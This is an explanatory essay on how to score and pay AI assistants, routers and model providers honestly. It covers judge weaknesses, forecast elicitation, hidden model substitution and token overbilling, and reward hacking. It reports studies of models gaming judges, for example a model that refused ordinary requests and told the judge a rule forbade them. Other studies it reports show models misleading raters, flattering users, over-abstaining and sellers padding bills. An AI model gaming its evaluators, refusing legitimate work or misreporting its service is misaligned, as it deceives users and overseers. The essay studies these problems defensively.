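The case against judges is weaker for summaries than it looks from the totals. Xu and colleagues tried only filler and rephrasing on the two summary datasets, so there were four tests per score. The GPT-5-mini judge passed all four, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 failed only on rephrased news summaries. The other two judges gave higher marks to rephrased texts in both datasets. All three information scores passed every test. None of the tests changed a summary to make its opinions more favourable, which is the change a commission would encourage.

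All the scores in the table detected every degradation of the hotel summaries. On the news summaries, the hardest degradation to detect was a new summary written from only the headline and first paragraph. GEM fell significantly, but neither the statement score nor any of the four judges detected it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave the new summaries higher marks, by 0.28 standard deviations. On the two sets of answers, its marks for texts written from the question alone rose by 0.69 and 1.18 standard deviations.

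Some of these rises may be correct. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote the replacement texts, and a modern model may well write a better answer from the question alone than the original. News articles also tend to put their main facts in the first paragraph.

### Why human ratings and resistance to gaming conflict

People like clear writing, and judges that imitate people reward it too. All four judges gave the long answers higher marks after a model rewrote them to hedge every claim, and also after it rewrote them to overstate every claim. Since opposite changes both raised the marks, the judges were probably responding to the smoother prose.

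Xu and colleagues count such a rise as a failure because the rewriting adds no information. A user may still prefer the clearer version, and the tests don't measure whether human ratings would also have risen. So part of the conflict is about what a score should reward. Information scores exclude readability by design, so a designer who wants readable answers has to reward readability separately.

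With a correlation of only 0.21, the statement score is also too noisy to set the payment for a single summary. Averaging over many summaries reduces random error but not consistent bias. Xu and colleagues suggest repeating the model's checks and using more unrelated references. Basing a score on mutual information doesn't guarantee that it will be sensible. One of the twelve variants they tested correlated negatively with human ratings on all four datasets, with a correlation as low as −0.40.

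### Choosing a score

| What the designer has | Score to use | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted texts on many similar cases | Extracted answers with a proper scoring rule | Loses probabilities and depends on the list of points |
| The same, plus human marks | Extracted answers with a rule fitted to the marks | Needs many marks for each type of case |
| An independent reference for each case, and a model that reveals token probabilities | log *p*(*y*\|*x*) − log *p*(*y*) | Some rewordings raise it |
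| An independent reference for each case, and a model that returns only text | Statement support, matching minus unrelated | Ignores inventions and is noisy for single texts |
| A reference, and nobody whose pay or training depends on the score | Model judge | Easy to manipulate |
| No reference | Peer prediction, or new references for a random sample | Shared errors, or the cost of writing references |

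On a small budget, the main difference between the methods is the number of model calls. A judge needs one call per summary. The statement score needs 50 checks if there are one matching and four unrelated references of ten statements each, although the designer can split each reference into statements once and reuse them. GEM can run on the designer's own hardware; Xu and colleagues used an 8-billion-parameter model that took about half a second per item. If scoring every summary is still too expensive, the designer can score a random sample, provided the operator can't tell which summaries are in it.

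For the hotel assistant, the best starting point is the statement score, with references from people neither hotel pays and a separate check for invented claims. A judge is still useful as a second measure that doesn't affect pay or training. If the judge's scores rise while the statement score stays flat, the assistant is probably writing more smoothly without telling users more.

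## Paying a system that chooses where a question goes

The scores described so far compare a report with something that exists regardless of what the report says, such as a hotel stay or a reference text. A router's report determines which answers are available for comparison, because nobody learns how the language models it passed over would have answered. Della Penna notes that this violates the condition that advice must not influence the assessment used to score it.

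### How a proper rule rewards a false forecast

Suppose a router knows that option 1 answers a question correctly with probability 0.6 and option 2 with probability 0.1. The designer asks the router to forecast both probabilities, uses the option with the higher forecast, and scores that forecast with the quadratic rule. An honest forecast of *p* has an expected loss of *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.24 for option 1 and 0.09 for option 2.

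The router therefore does better if the designer uses option 2. The router can make this happen by reporting 0.05 for option 1 and an honest 0.1 for option 2. Nobody tests the false 0.05, and the router's expected loss falls from 0.24 to 0.09, but the user's chance of a correct answer falls from 0.6 to 0.1.

The rule favours predictable options, which can be good ones. With the two hotels, the expected loss is 0.16 for A and 0.24 for B, so the router would happen to recommend the better hotel. But the quadratic rule is *symmetric*, meaning it works the same way if success and failure swap places, so an option that fails nine times in ten is as attractive to the router as one that succeeds nine times in ten. Othman and Sandholm (2010) proved that no symmetric rule can guarantee both the best choice and an honest forecast for it when the designer always uses the option with the highest forecast.

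Markets have the same weakness. In 1999, Robin Hanson proposed *decision markets*, in which experts bet on what would follow from each option, and the organiser cancels bets on options that nobody takes. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) gives the example of a company choosing between solar and wind energy. The market puts the chance of a profit at 2/3 for solar and 2/5 for wind. The last expert to bet agrees about wind but knows the chance for solar is only 1/3.

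If this expert is honest, the company chooses wind, and the expert earns nothing because the wind forecast needed no correction. If the expert also claims that wind is certain to fail, the company chooses solar, and the expert can expect to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast. The expert is paid for finding out that solar is bad only if the company invests in it.

### Trying every option some of the time

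One repair is to use each option with some probability and divide its score by that probability. Suppose the designer uses option 1 for 90% of questions and option 2 for 10%. An honest router's expected loss is

*0.9 × 0.24 / 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.09 / 0.1 = 0.33.*

The probabilities cancel, so the total does not depend on how the designer splits the questions, and the router has no reason to influence the split. Reporting 0.05 for option 1 would add (0.05 − 0.6)², or about 0.30, to the expected loss.

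Chen and colleagues prove that this works with any bounded, strictly proper score. They also prove that a designer who wants honest forecasts for every option must give each one a positive chance of being used. Otherwise, two routers could disagree only about an option the designer never uses. Every report would then have the same expected score for both routers, so the same report would be best for both, even though it couldn't be honest for both. A few exceptions exist with a single forecaster, but Chen and colleagues consider them unlikely to matter in practice.

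The drawback is that some users get the worse option. In this example, using option 2 for 10% of questions loses 0.1 × (0.6 − 0.1) = 0.05 correct answers per question. The designer can reduce this to 0.005 by using option 2 only 1% of the time, but must multiply option 2's score by 100. If option 2 succeeds after an honest forecast of 0.1, the router loses 0.81 × 100 = 81 points, compared with an average loss of 0.33. A firm that can't bear large losses couldn't accept such a contract.

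The designer must also be willing to run the trials. Once a forecast has shown that option 2 is nearly useless, the designer is tempted to skip the trials, and a router that expects this has no reason to be honest about option 2.

When the options are language models, the designer can run the trials by sending a random 10% of questions to both models, showing the user only the recommended model's answer, and scoring the other answer in the background. This takes some extra computing, but users don't lose any correct answers because of the trials. It requires a way to grade the hidden answer, so it suits a coding question with automatic tests better than a question whose only grade is the user's reaction. It also doesn't work for hotels, because a guest can't stay at both on the same night.

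### Paying a share of the gain

A designer who only needs the best option can ask for a recommendation and pay the router a fixed share of the user's realised gain. If a correct answer is worth 1 to the user and the share is 10%, the router expects 0.06 from recommending option 1 and 0.01 from recommending option 2. Any positive share makes the better option pay the router more, so the designer can always follow the recommendation. But the router earns nothing extra for reporting that option 1 has a 0.6 chance of being correct, so the designer learns which option is better but not how good it is.

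The designer can also learn the router's forecast for the option it recommends by selling it shares at a rising price, as *Decision Scoring Rules* (Oesterheld and Conitzer) explains. Suppose each share pays 1 if the answer is correct, the router can buy fractions of a share, and the price of the next share is half the number already bought. If the router recommends option 1 and thinks it has a 0.6 chance of being correct, it buys until the price reaches 0.6, which happens at 1.2 shares. It pays 0.36 in total and expects 0.72 back, a profit of 0.36. If it instead recommended option 2, which it gives a 0.1 chance, it would buy only 0.2 shares and expect a profit of 0.01. The designer can therefore work out the forecast from the number of shares the router buys.

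These payments equal the RLCR training reward, which is correctness minus the quadratic loss. Under either scheme, a router that recommends option 1 gains 0.84 if the answer is correct and loses 0.36 if it is wrong. The router must therefore be able to bear a loss, which it would never have to do if it were paid a fixed share.

Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that every proper scheme for a designer who always follows the recommendation amounts to giving or selling the adviser such shares. They also show that no such scheme can strictly reward honesty about anything beyond the recommended option's expected gain. For example, one supplier may always deliver an answer worth 50, while another delivers one worth 100 half the time and 0 otherwise. A user who can't accept a worthless answer would want to know which supplier is which. But if the router earned more for describing the spread accurately,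 it would favour the supplier whose results are easier to describe, even if that supplier were slightly worse on average.

With several advisers, the same result means that none may profit when the user does badly, and that an adviser with nothing new to add still expects to be paid.

Two forecasters can also keep each other honest without random trials. In Hudson's *Joint Scoring Rules* (2024), the designer takes the higher of the two forecasts for each option, uses the option that then looks best, and pays each forecaster according to how far it beats the other. If both understate option 1, the designer uses option 2 and neither gains. A forecaster that switches to an honest 0.6 gets option 1 chosen and beats its rival by 0.30. Hudson proves that the designer uses the best option in any equilibrium. The calculation assumes that both forecasters know the true probabilities and have separate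 owners. A firm that owned both would not care which one won.

| Scheme | Correct answers per question | What the designer learns |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic loss on the option used | 0.10 | a false figure for option 1 |
| Option 2 used 10% of the time, scores divided by probability | 0.55 | both probabilities |
| Fixed share of the gain | 0.60 | which option is better |
| Shares sold at a rising price | 0.60 | the same, and that its chance is 0.6 |
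| Two forecasters scored against each other | 0.60 | the same, and that its chance is 0.6 |

All of these schemes assume that the router has no other stake in the choice, such as a commission. Craig Boutilier's *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) deals with such stakes by compensating the expert for what it loses when the decision goes against its interests. In the two-hotel example, the designer would pay the operator 7 whenever the user books hotel A. The designer must know both commissions to do this, and Boutilier's model also assumes that the decision doesn't affect the event being forecast.

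### When the router also pays for the model

Paying a router a share of the gain can still lead it to choose the wrong model if it bears the costs. Suppose a correct answer is worth 50 cents to the user. A large model is right 90% of the time and costs 3 cents per question, and a small one is right 80% of the time and costs half a cent. After costs, the large model is worth 42 cents per question and the small one 39.5. But a router that receives 10% of the value and pays for the model itself earns 1.5 cents with the large model and 3.5 with the small one. It would earn more with the large model only if its share were above 50%. More generally, Dütting and colleagues cite a result that when an agent bears the costs and has *n* possible actions, the best fixed share may leave the payer with as little as 1/*n* of what the best contract would provide.

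The user could reimburse the cost of the model and pay the router 10% of what remains, but this works only if the router truthfully reports which model it used. If it does, it earns 4.2 cents with the large model and 3.95 with the small one, so it chooses correctly. But it can earn 6.2 cents by running the small model and claiming to have used the large one, because it receives 3 cents in reimbursement, spends half a cent, and still gets 3.7 cents as its share.

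### Hidden substitution

Developers usually buy access to language models through an API (application programming interface), which lets one program send requests to another. They can buy from the company that made the model, from a provider that hosts it, or from a *gateway* such as OpenRouter, which offers models from many providers. As *API-TAIL* (2026) points out, customers choose and pay for a model by name but get back only text. A seller can therefore answer some requests with a cheaper model and bill for the advertised one, and the customer can't detect this from any single answer.

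The seller doesn't have to switch to an entirely different model. *Pay for The Second-Best Service* (Cao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) mentions replacing Qwen3-235B-A22B with its much smaller sibling Qwen3-30B-A3B, cutting the amount of reasoning without telling the user, or running a *quantised* copy, which stores the model's numbers at lower precision to reduce computation.

Zhang, Zhang and Qin (2026), in *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?*, present a method called IRIS for detecting substitution from the text alone. It asks a service for random digits or short random strings. Language models are poor sources of randomness, and each has its own habits, such as favouring certain digits. IRIS learns these habits from a trusted copy of the advertised model and from likely substitutes, then counts how many of the suspect service's answers look untypical of the advertised model. The share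 of requests that went to the substitute is approximately

*(untypical share observed − share for the advertised model) / (share for the substitute − share for the advertised model).*

If 2% of the advertised model's answers look atypical, 52% of the substitute's do, and 17% of the service's do, then the substitute handled (17 − 2) / (52 − 2) = 30% of the requests. In tests on commercial models, IRIS detected substitution at this level 85% of the time and wrongly flagged honest services 1.7% of the time, counting only pairs of models that its probes could tell apart well enough. Halving the substitute's share roughly doubles the number of queries needed to detect it.

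### What the measurements have found

Zhang and colleagues also ran IRIS on live services to compare providers that claimed to offer the same model, and it found differences in 14 of 15 pairs. The researchers attribute these to quantisation and to differences in low-level code, so the result isn't evidence of fraud. But two offers under the same model name may still differ in quality, and a router that picks the cheapest may choose a worse version.

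The evidence is more worrying for *shadow APIs*, unofficial services that resell access to well-known models. Zhang and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which about 45.8% of the endpoints (the addresses that accept requests) failed a check of the model's identity. One sold as GPT-5 appeared to be GLM-4-9B, a far smaller model. They also cite GateScope, a study of live gateways that recorded silent downgrades, switched models and bills that didn't match usage. The 45.8% figure shouldn't be applied to established gateways, which have more reputation to lose. These studies can't establish motive, and Zhang and colleagues list misconfiguration and cost control as possible causes alongside misrepresentation.

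Substitution is harder to prove because honest sellers run the same model in different ways. A different temperature (a setting that makes answers more or less varied) or default system prompt changes all of a seller's answers, and a test may mistake this for a different model. *API-TAIL* reports that when competing tests had to allow for such legitimate settings, they had no power to detect a 10% substitution from 200 requests. Quantised copies are also hard to detect, because their answers are so similar to the original model's. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) cites earlier work in which methods that identify a model from its outputs failed to detect them.

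A seller that expects an audit can also try to recognise the test questions and answer those honestly. The rank-based test makes this harder by using ordinary questions and asking each only once. The model can also be run on secure hardware that certifies which model produced each answer, but the seller has to agree to install it.

### Paying for second-best service

Cao and colleagues reward providers for results, without trying to determine which model ran. In their setting, a user has *T* questions to distribute among several providers, each with a public price per token. A provider secretly chooses how much to spend on each answer and may report more tokens than it generated. The user pays for the reported tokens, sees how good the answer was, and decides where to send the next question.

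Two benchmarks describe what the user could hope for. Suppose three honest providers would give the user a net benefit of 10, 8 and 5 per question. The *first-best* result is 10, from always using the best provider. The *second-best* result is 8, what the runner-up would have given. The mechanism, which the user announces in advance, aims for the second-best result in four phases:

1. The user sends the same number of test questions to every provider and calculates the average net benefit from each.
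2. The provider with the highest average gets most of the remaining questions. The user tells it the runner-up's average and keeps using it as long as its own running average doesn't fall noticeably below that figure.
3. The user sends a batch of questions to each provider without checking the answers. The chosen provider gets its batch only if it passed the checks in phase 2.
4. The user sends more unchecked questions to each provider, and the number rises with the quality of its test answers and falls with the length it billed for them.

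In the last two phases, a provider can use its cheapest model and bill for the maximum length. These questions are in effect a bonus, and the formula in phase 4 makes honesty in the test phase more profitable than cheating. In phase 2, the best provider keeps the difference between 10 and 8, but no more, by using a cheaper model or inflating the bill, much like the winner of an auction who pays only the second-highest bid.

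The user can't do much better than this. Cao and colleagues prove that no mechanism that makes providers' intended behaviour approximately optimal can guarantee the second-best result plus any fixed fraction of the gap to the first-best, however small. In the example, no such mechanism can guarantee even 8.02 per question in the long run. The best provider can always act as if it were barely better than the runner-up, and rewarding it enough to reveal its real quality would take more than the *T* questions the user has.

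Their positive result is that the user's total benefit falls short of the second-best total by at most an amount that grows like

*T^(1−ε) log T + T^(2ε),*

where ε is a setting between 0 and 1/2. This grows more slowly than *T*, so the shortfall per question shrinks towards zero. It does so slowly, however. At the setting of 0.3 that Cao and colleagues use, going from one million to 100 million questions cuts the tolerance in the phase 2 check only by about two-thirds. The mechanism might suit a gateway or a large company but not a single developer.

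A simulation ran a million questions with three providers, using recorded answers from models such as GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 to a problem about flows through a network. Each provider could choose among six strategies, and the best provider earned most by following the intended one, under which it still cheated within the rules. The user's benefit from that provider was then about 611,000 on average, in units where a perfect answer is worth 1. That is about a quarter less than the 808,000 or so the user would have received if the provider had been honest throughout.

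Six strategies are too few to show that no other would pay better, and the theorems rely on strong assumptions. They assume that providers do not collude, although the best provider and the runner-up would both have a reason to. They also assume that each provider knows how well its models perform and that spending more always improves the result for the user. The theoretical model defines an honest provider as one that spends its entire price on the answer, so such a provider makes no profit. Real providers earn a margin that they would lose if the customer left, so they may behave better than the theory predicts.

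### Charging by the character

A provider can also inflate a bill without changing the answer. Artola Velasco, Tsirtsis and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?*, use the example of a user who asks for the oldest city in the world. The model generates "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus". The provider can double the charge by reporting four tokens, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and the user can't tell because the text is the same.

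If providers had to disclose the probability of each token, a strange division like this would often look implausible. Artola Velasco and colleagues show that finding the longest plausible division is computationally hard. But a dishonest provider doesn't need the longest one, and the researchers' simple search method found longer, plausible divisions that brought in more money than the search cost.

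They prove that a scheme that prices each token separately removes a provider's motive to misreport tokens altogether only if each token's price is the sum of the prices of its characters. Suppose "Dam" cost more than "D", "a" and "m" together. A provider whose model had generated the three letters separately could then earn more by reporting "Dam". If "Dam" cost less, a provider whose model had generated "Dam" could earn more by reporting the three letters. If all characters also have the same price, "Damascus" costs eight times that price however the provider divides it.

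A provider whose tokens average four characters could charge a quarter of its per-token price for each character and earn about the same overall. It would earn less on short tokens and more on long ones, because its computing costs still depend on the number of tokens.

Charging by the character makes the charge for visible text easy to check, but a provider can still pad the text or substitute a cheaper model. The user also can't count the characters in hidden reasoning that the provider bills for.

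### Routers that choose the model openly

A router that chooses the model for the user can favour some suppliers without mislabelling anything. Suppose it charges the user 4 cents for any answer, and two suppliers charge it 1 cent and 3 cents. It keeps 3 cents when it uses the cheaper supplier and 1 cent when it uses the other, so it has a reason to choose the cheaper one even for questions where the other is much better. IRIS would not detect this, because the named model did produce the answer. Neither the model's name nor the answer's text reveals the router's margin.

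A designer buying such a service can ask the router to pass on each supplier's price unchanged and charge a fixed fee per request. This removes the 2-cent difference, as equal commissions do for hotels, provided the suppliers don't pay the router separately. A percentage fee would favour the more expensive model. A fixed fee doesn't reward careful choice, so the designer could also pay the router a small share of the user's gain after subtracting the supplier's price.

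## How systems raise their scores without informing the user

The payments and scores in the earlier sections reward honesty if they are calculated correctly. In practice, a user, a paid rater or another language model has to estimate them and makes errors. When training teaches a model to exploit those errors, researchers call it *reward hacking*, a form of gaming. *Sailing by the Stars* (2025), a survey of methods for learning from rewards, attributes it to the difficulty of writing a reward that fully captures what the designer wants. How a system games a score depends largely on what the score measures.

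### Pushing a score too far

In an early case, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (*Learning to Summarize from Human Feedback*, 2020) asked people to compare pairs of summaries of Reddit posts, and trained a *reward model* on their choices to predict what people will prefer. They then trained a summariser to score well with the reward model. With light training, it wrote summaries that people preferred to its earlier ones. With heavier training, the predicted ratings kept rising while people liked the summaries less, until the predictions were negatively correlated with people's actual preferences.

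Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They let one large reward model stand in for human raters and trained smaller ones on its verdicts. Let *d* be the distance between the optimised system and the original, defined as the square root of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. When the system generated many answers and kept the one that the small reward model scored highest, the true gain followed the formula

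*gain = d(α − βd),*

where α and β depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at *d* = α/(2β) and back to zero at twice that distance. With α = 2 and β = 0.5, the best distance is 2, which corresponds to choosing among about 150 answers, and the gain there is 2. At a distance of 4 nothing is left of it, although the small reward model's score is still rising. Reinforcement learning produced a similar rise and fall. Larger reward models put off the decline. A penalty for moving away from the original model worked much like stopping the training earlier.

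### User approval

Flattery is often the easiest way to win a user's approval. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because the model had become too agreeable. According to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the reward that had limited flattery. Results from trials with a small group of users before the launch had looked good.

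Scoring answers by human approval can also reward persuasive errors. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, trained models by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) and then gave people three to ten minutes to check each answer. The tasks were questions about long passages and programming problems. After the training, people approved more answers, but the answers were not correct more often. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points on the reading questions and 18 on the programs. Although nobody had asked the models to deceive, they had learned to select or invent supporting evidence and to write faulty programs that passed the simple tests a rater would try. A rater with a few minutes is a fair stand-in for a user who seldom opens the sources.

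*Machine Bullshit* (2025) reports a similar result from a marketplace test. After RLHF, evaluators gave the top rating to more than 80% of the model's responses, a 48% increase. The model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and *paltering* (misleading somebody with true statements). The steering summary of the two hotels in the first section is an example of paltering, and a user who has just read about a rooftop pool may well give it the top rating.

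### Clicks, purchases and later regret

A designer learns even less from a purchase than from a rating, because the buyer may not have liked the advice. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained language models to win over simulated audiences. In the sales task, a 6.3% increase in sales came with a 14% increase in deceptive marketing, although the models had instructions to stay truthful. Real customers might be easier or harder to fool than simulated ones.

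Operators usually receive a user's rating or purchase before a bad recommendation has done its harm. Suppose 90% of users like a glowing recommendation of hotel B when they read it, and 70% like a sober recommendation of hotel A. After their stays, 60% of hotel B's guests and 80% of hotel A's are satisfied. An operator that trains its assistant on the early ratings will teach it to recommend B. If the operator instead asks users the same question a week later and trains on those answers, the assistant will learn to recommend A.

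Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested a version of this remedy in *RLHS: Mitigating Misalignment in RLHF with Hindsight Simulation*. Because real outcomes take time, a language model simulated the results of the advice, and evaluators saw the simulation before rating the advice. In a study with human participants, models trained on these ratings helped users reach their goals better than models trained on immediate ratings, and users were more satisfied with them. The method depends on an accurate simulation, and hindsight would add nothing if the simulated guests always enjoyed hotel B. For hotels, real reports after the stay are slow but probably worth the wait, as long as disappointed guests respond as often as satisfied ones.

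### Model judges

Human ratings are too expensive for most training runs, so developers often use a language model as the judge. Xu and colleagues found that such judges give higher marks to smoother or more confident wording, but their tests didn't include any training.

In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) treated a large open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, as the standard of quality and trained smaller judges to reproduce its scores from 0 to 9. They then trained three other models to earn high scores from the small judges and used gpt-oss-120b to check the results.

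Every judge that scored answers without reasoning first failed, whatever its size. Most of the models in training eventually earned the maximum score of 9 from their judge, while their scores from the much larger gpt-oss-120b fell. Larger judges only delayed this decline. Giving the largest of the small judges a list of criteria for each question raised its agreement with gpt-oss-120b from 87.8 to 89.7, where 100 is perfect, but the model trained against it still gamed it. Adding a KL penalty didn't prevent the gaming either. High agreement on a fixed set of answers is therefore weak evidence that a judge will stay reliable when a model is trained against it.

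Judges that reasoned before scoring seemed to do much better, because the large model's marks rose too. But when Liu and colleagues read the outputs, they found that one of the trained models, based on Llama-3.1-8B, was refusing ordinary requests and adding text aimed at the judge, claiming that a rule forbade the request and that the refusal was correct. It did this consistently in the 100 or so examples they inspected. The large model kept giving high marks even after they rewrote its instructions to target the trick. On the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama-based model scored 89.6%, ahead of Gemini 2.5 at 85.2%.

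A designer who relied on the large model as an independent check would have noticed nothing wrong. A second judge helps only if its errors differ from the first judge's, and two language models may share more errors than their makers expect.

### Giving the judge a critic

Another approach is to add an opponent that argues against the answer. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini model on competition-style maths problems with a weaker Gemini model as the judge. They used the correct answers only to measure accuracy. With the judge but no opponent, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked at 72.6% and then fell.

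The researchers then added a critic, which was the same model given the task of convincing the judge that the solution was wrong. If the solver received a reward of 0.75, the critic received 0.25. Accuracy now peaked at 74.7% and stayed near its peak for much longer. Training on the correct answers reached 77.3%, so adding the critic closed a little under half of the gap. The 2-point gain is small, but the stability is valuable because a designer without an answer key can't tell when to stop training.

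The critic could also game the judge. In early runs without a word limit, it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time. Limits of up to 150 words prevented this, but Kenton and colleagues note that they also stop the critic from explaining complicated faults. In the hotel example, 150 words would be plenty to point out that a summary left out the 40 disappointed guests at B. But the judge might still weigh that omission incorrectly, because a slanted emphasis is harder to demonstrate than a mistake in algebra.

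### Predicting which flaw a model will find

A designer can estimate which of a judge's flaws a model will exploit first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, multiply how often the model produces a certain kind of bad answer by how often the judge accepts it. Anyone can measure both rates before training. Suppose a training step uses 256 answers. If 1% have flaw X and the judge accepts 90% of those, answers with X earn about 2.3 rewards per step. If 4% have flaw Y and the judge accepts half of those, answers with Y earn about 5.1, so training should reinforce Y first.

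In 12 of the 36 main training runs against seven judges, models exploited a flaw. The first flaw they exploited had the highest product in all 12 runs, but it was the flaw the judge accepted most often in only six. A judge's overall accuracy did not predict whether models would exploit it. On hard questions, models exploited the more accurate of two related judges in all three runs and the less accurate one in only one of three.

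Exploitation occurred only on hard questions because of how the training method assigns credit. The method compares eight answers to the same question and credits each according to how many standard deviations its reward is above or below the group's average. If the judge accepts only one of the eight, that answer gets a credit of 2.47. If the judge accepts seven, each of those gets 0.35. A trick that succeeds where every honest attempt fails therefore has a large effect on the model. For an intermediary, the risky questions are probably those on which its sources contain little information.

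Lyu and colleagues used a small model and maths problems in their experiment, and they had to plant the flaws. The original model produced them only 19 times in 174,760 answers, and no exploitation occurred in the runs without planted flaws. The method also ranks only flaws that the designer thought to list. Still, it takes few resources to run and uses information that a test of the judge alone doesn't provide.

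### Factual precision

Charm does less to raise factual precision, the share of an answer's claims that are correct, but a system can still raise it by making only claims it is unlikely to get wrong. An answer whose only claim is correct has a precision of 1, higher than the 0.9 for an answer with 45 correct claims out of 50. A system can also raise its precision by adding true but irrelevant claims.

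Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, met the second problem in early training runs at Meta. Asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney and went on to list a large number of correct facts about immigration law. They therefore tried a reward with three parts:

*F/(T + 1) + λ log(1 + F) + μ × preference,*

where *F* is the number of supported claims, *T* is the total number of claims, and preference is 1 if a judge prefers the answer to the original model's and 0 otherwise. The weights λ and μ set how much detail and relevance count. The table gives averages over six tests for Llama-3.1-8B. The win rate is how often GPT-4o preferred the trained model's answer to the original's.

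| Reward | Precision | Supported claims per answer | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Precision | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| Precision and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| Precision and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |
| All three, low weight on detail | 67.1% | 32.8 | 51.8% |
| All three, high weight on detail | 67.0% | 44.2 | 45.7% |

A designer who looked only at precision and the number of supported claims would pick the reward for precision and detail, which had the worst win rate. According to Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, this reward led to answers filled with general statements that were true but irrelevant.

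They also warn that rewarding precision shortens answers, but in the table the precision reward increased the number of supported claims, probably because of the 1 added to its denominator. One correct claim out of one scores 0.5, and 20 out of 20 score 0.95, so even this "precision" reward favors longer answers. No people took part in the evaluation, and the doubts about model judges apply to its GPT-4o win rate.

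*Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (Amatya, Setty and colleagues, 2026) reports an independent replication of the Meta method and four others, none of which reproduced its published results in full. On a common set of tests, apart from two results on long answers, none significantly improved on the untrained model. The replicated Meta method had only a tenth of the original training, so its small gain in precision on biographies, from 35.8% to 36.9%, doesn't refute the published figures. But 36% of its biographies contained supported claims that were irrelevant to the request. For all the methods that gave long answers, removing irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 15 points. Another method, designed for short questions, replied to requests for long texts with a single word.

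### All-or-nothing scores and coverage

*Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) used a simpler reward of 1 if nothing in the answer contradicts the retrieved documents and 0 otherwise. The average number of claims in a biography fell from 30.0 to 13.6, while the number of correct ones barely changed, from 8.8 to 8.6. The answers became shorter mainly because they contained fewer errors. The model's score on AlpacaEval, a test of general helpfulness, fell by 1.4%, compared with 22.8% under a reward based on the percentage of correct claims.

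This is a good result, but an answer that says nothing also earns 1, because it contradicts nothing. The researchers kept the model informative with a KL penalty and a rule to stop training if any test of general ability dropped by more than 10%. An operator that copied the reward without these safeguards could end up with an assistant that says almost nothing. The hotel summary that steers the user would also earn 1, because everything in it is true.

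Scoring coverage together with precision addresses both cases. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) adds a score for the truthfulness of an answer's claims to the share of a factual checklist that the answer covers. A harmonic mean is stricter, because a high value on one measure can't make up for a very low value on the other. With the six hotel facts as the checklist, "Hotel B has a rooftop pool" has a precision of 1 and a coverage of 1/6, so its harmonic mean is 0.29. A summary that conveys four of the facts and adds one error has a precision of 4/5 and a coverage of 4/6, so its harmonic mean is 0.73. The designer must still weight the facts by how much they matter to the choice. The published method builds its checklist from the original model's existing knowledge, which avoids web searches, but an intermediary would have to build the list from the sources it has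 been given.

### When declining pays too well

Rewarding a system for saying "I don't know" can teach it to decline every question. *KARL* (2026) describes how this happens. Early in training, a model's responses in a group are often all wrong except for one abstention. If abstaining earns more than a wrong answer, the abstention scores above the group's average, and training makes abstaining more common. The model may then stop attempting questions that it could have learned to answer.

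The right reward for saying "I don't know" varies between models. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) trained two small models on medical multiple-choice questions. With a reward of −0.5, Granite-3.3-2B never abstained. At −0.25 it abstained on 7% of questions, and at 0.3 on all of them. With the same reward of 0.3, Qwen-3-4B abstained on 41% and cut its wrong answers from 32.5% to 10.3%. The reward did not work on open-ended questions, because the original model hardly ever said "I don't know" and a reward can only strengthen behaviour, good or bad, that already appears.

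A metric that leaves out refusals can hide how rarely a system answers. Amatya and colleagues found that one published model declined most of the questions on the SimpleQA test, and that its score rose from 2.00 to 5.71 because the metric excludes refusals from the total. The number of correct answers per question asked would have been more informative.

### Why an honest equilibrium can fail in training

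An equilibrium result shows that honesty has the highest expected score when the score has no error. But training reinforces whatever scored well, including answers that scored well by mistake. Suppose that true quality and the error in the score are independent and follow bell curves with the same spread. Answers that score 2 points above average are then, on average, only 1 point above average in quality. Quality still improves, so ordinary random error can't explain the declines that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured. Those declines require unusual answers whose scores are far too high, like the refusals that gpt-oss-120b rated highly, and long training gives a model many chances to find them.

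There is a second difficulty, which would remain even if the score were exact. An auction pays for honest bids every time, because the winner really does get the object. A model in use receives no reward for an honest answer, so its honesty depends on how it generalises from training. Friedl and colleagues draw this contrast to explain why mechanism design doesn't solve their problem. Their impossibility theorem, which the first section introduced with the weather reports, assumes the following:

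- The model and its developers describe the world with the same variables, and the model is not mistaken about what it observes.
- The model is *robustly capable*, meaning that it finds the best strategy for its goal under any change in conditions.
- The evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other conditions.
- The training method has no preference among capable models that earn the same reward.

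Under these assumptions, training may produce an *evaluation simulator*, a model that gives whatever answer the evaluator would consider true. The last assumption is the one a designer can try to avoid. A method that used evidence from inside the model, and not just its answers, might favour an honest model over a simulator. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on such methods but don't propose one.

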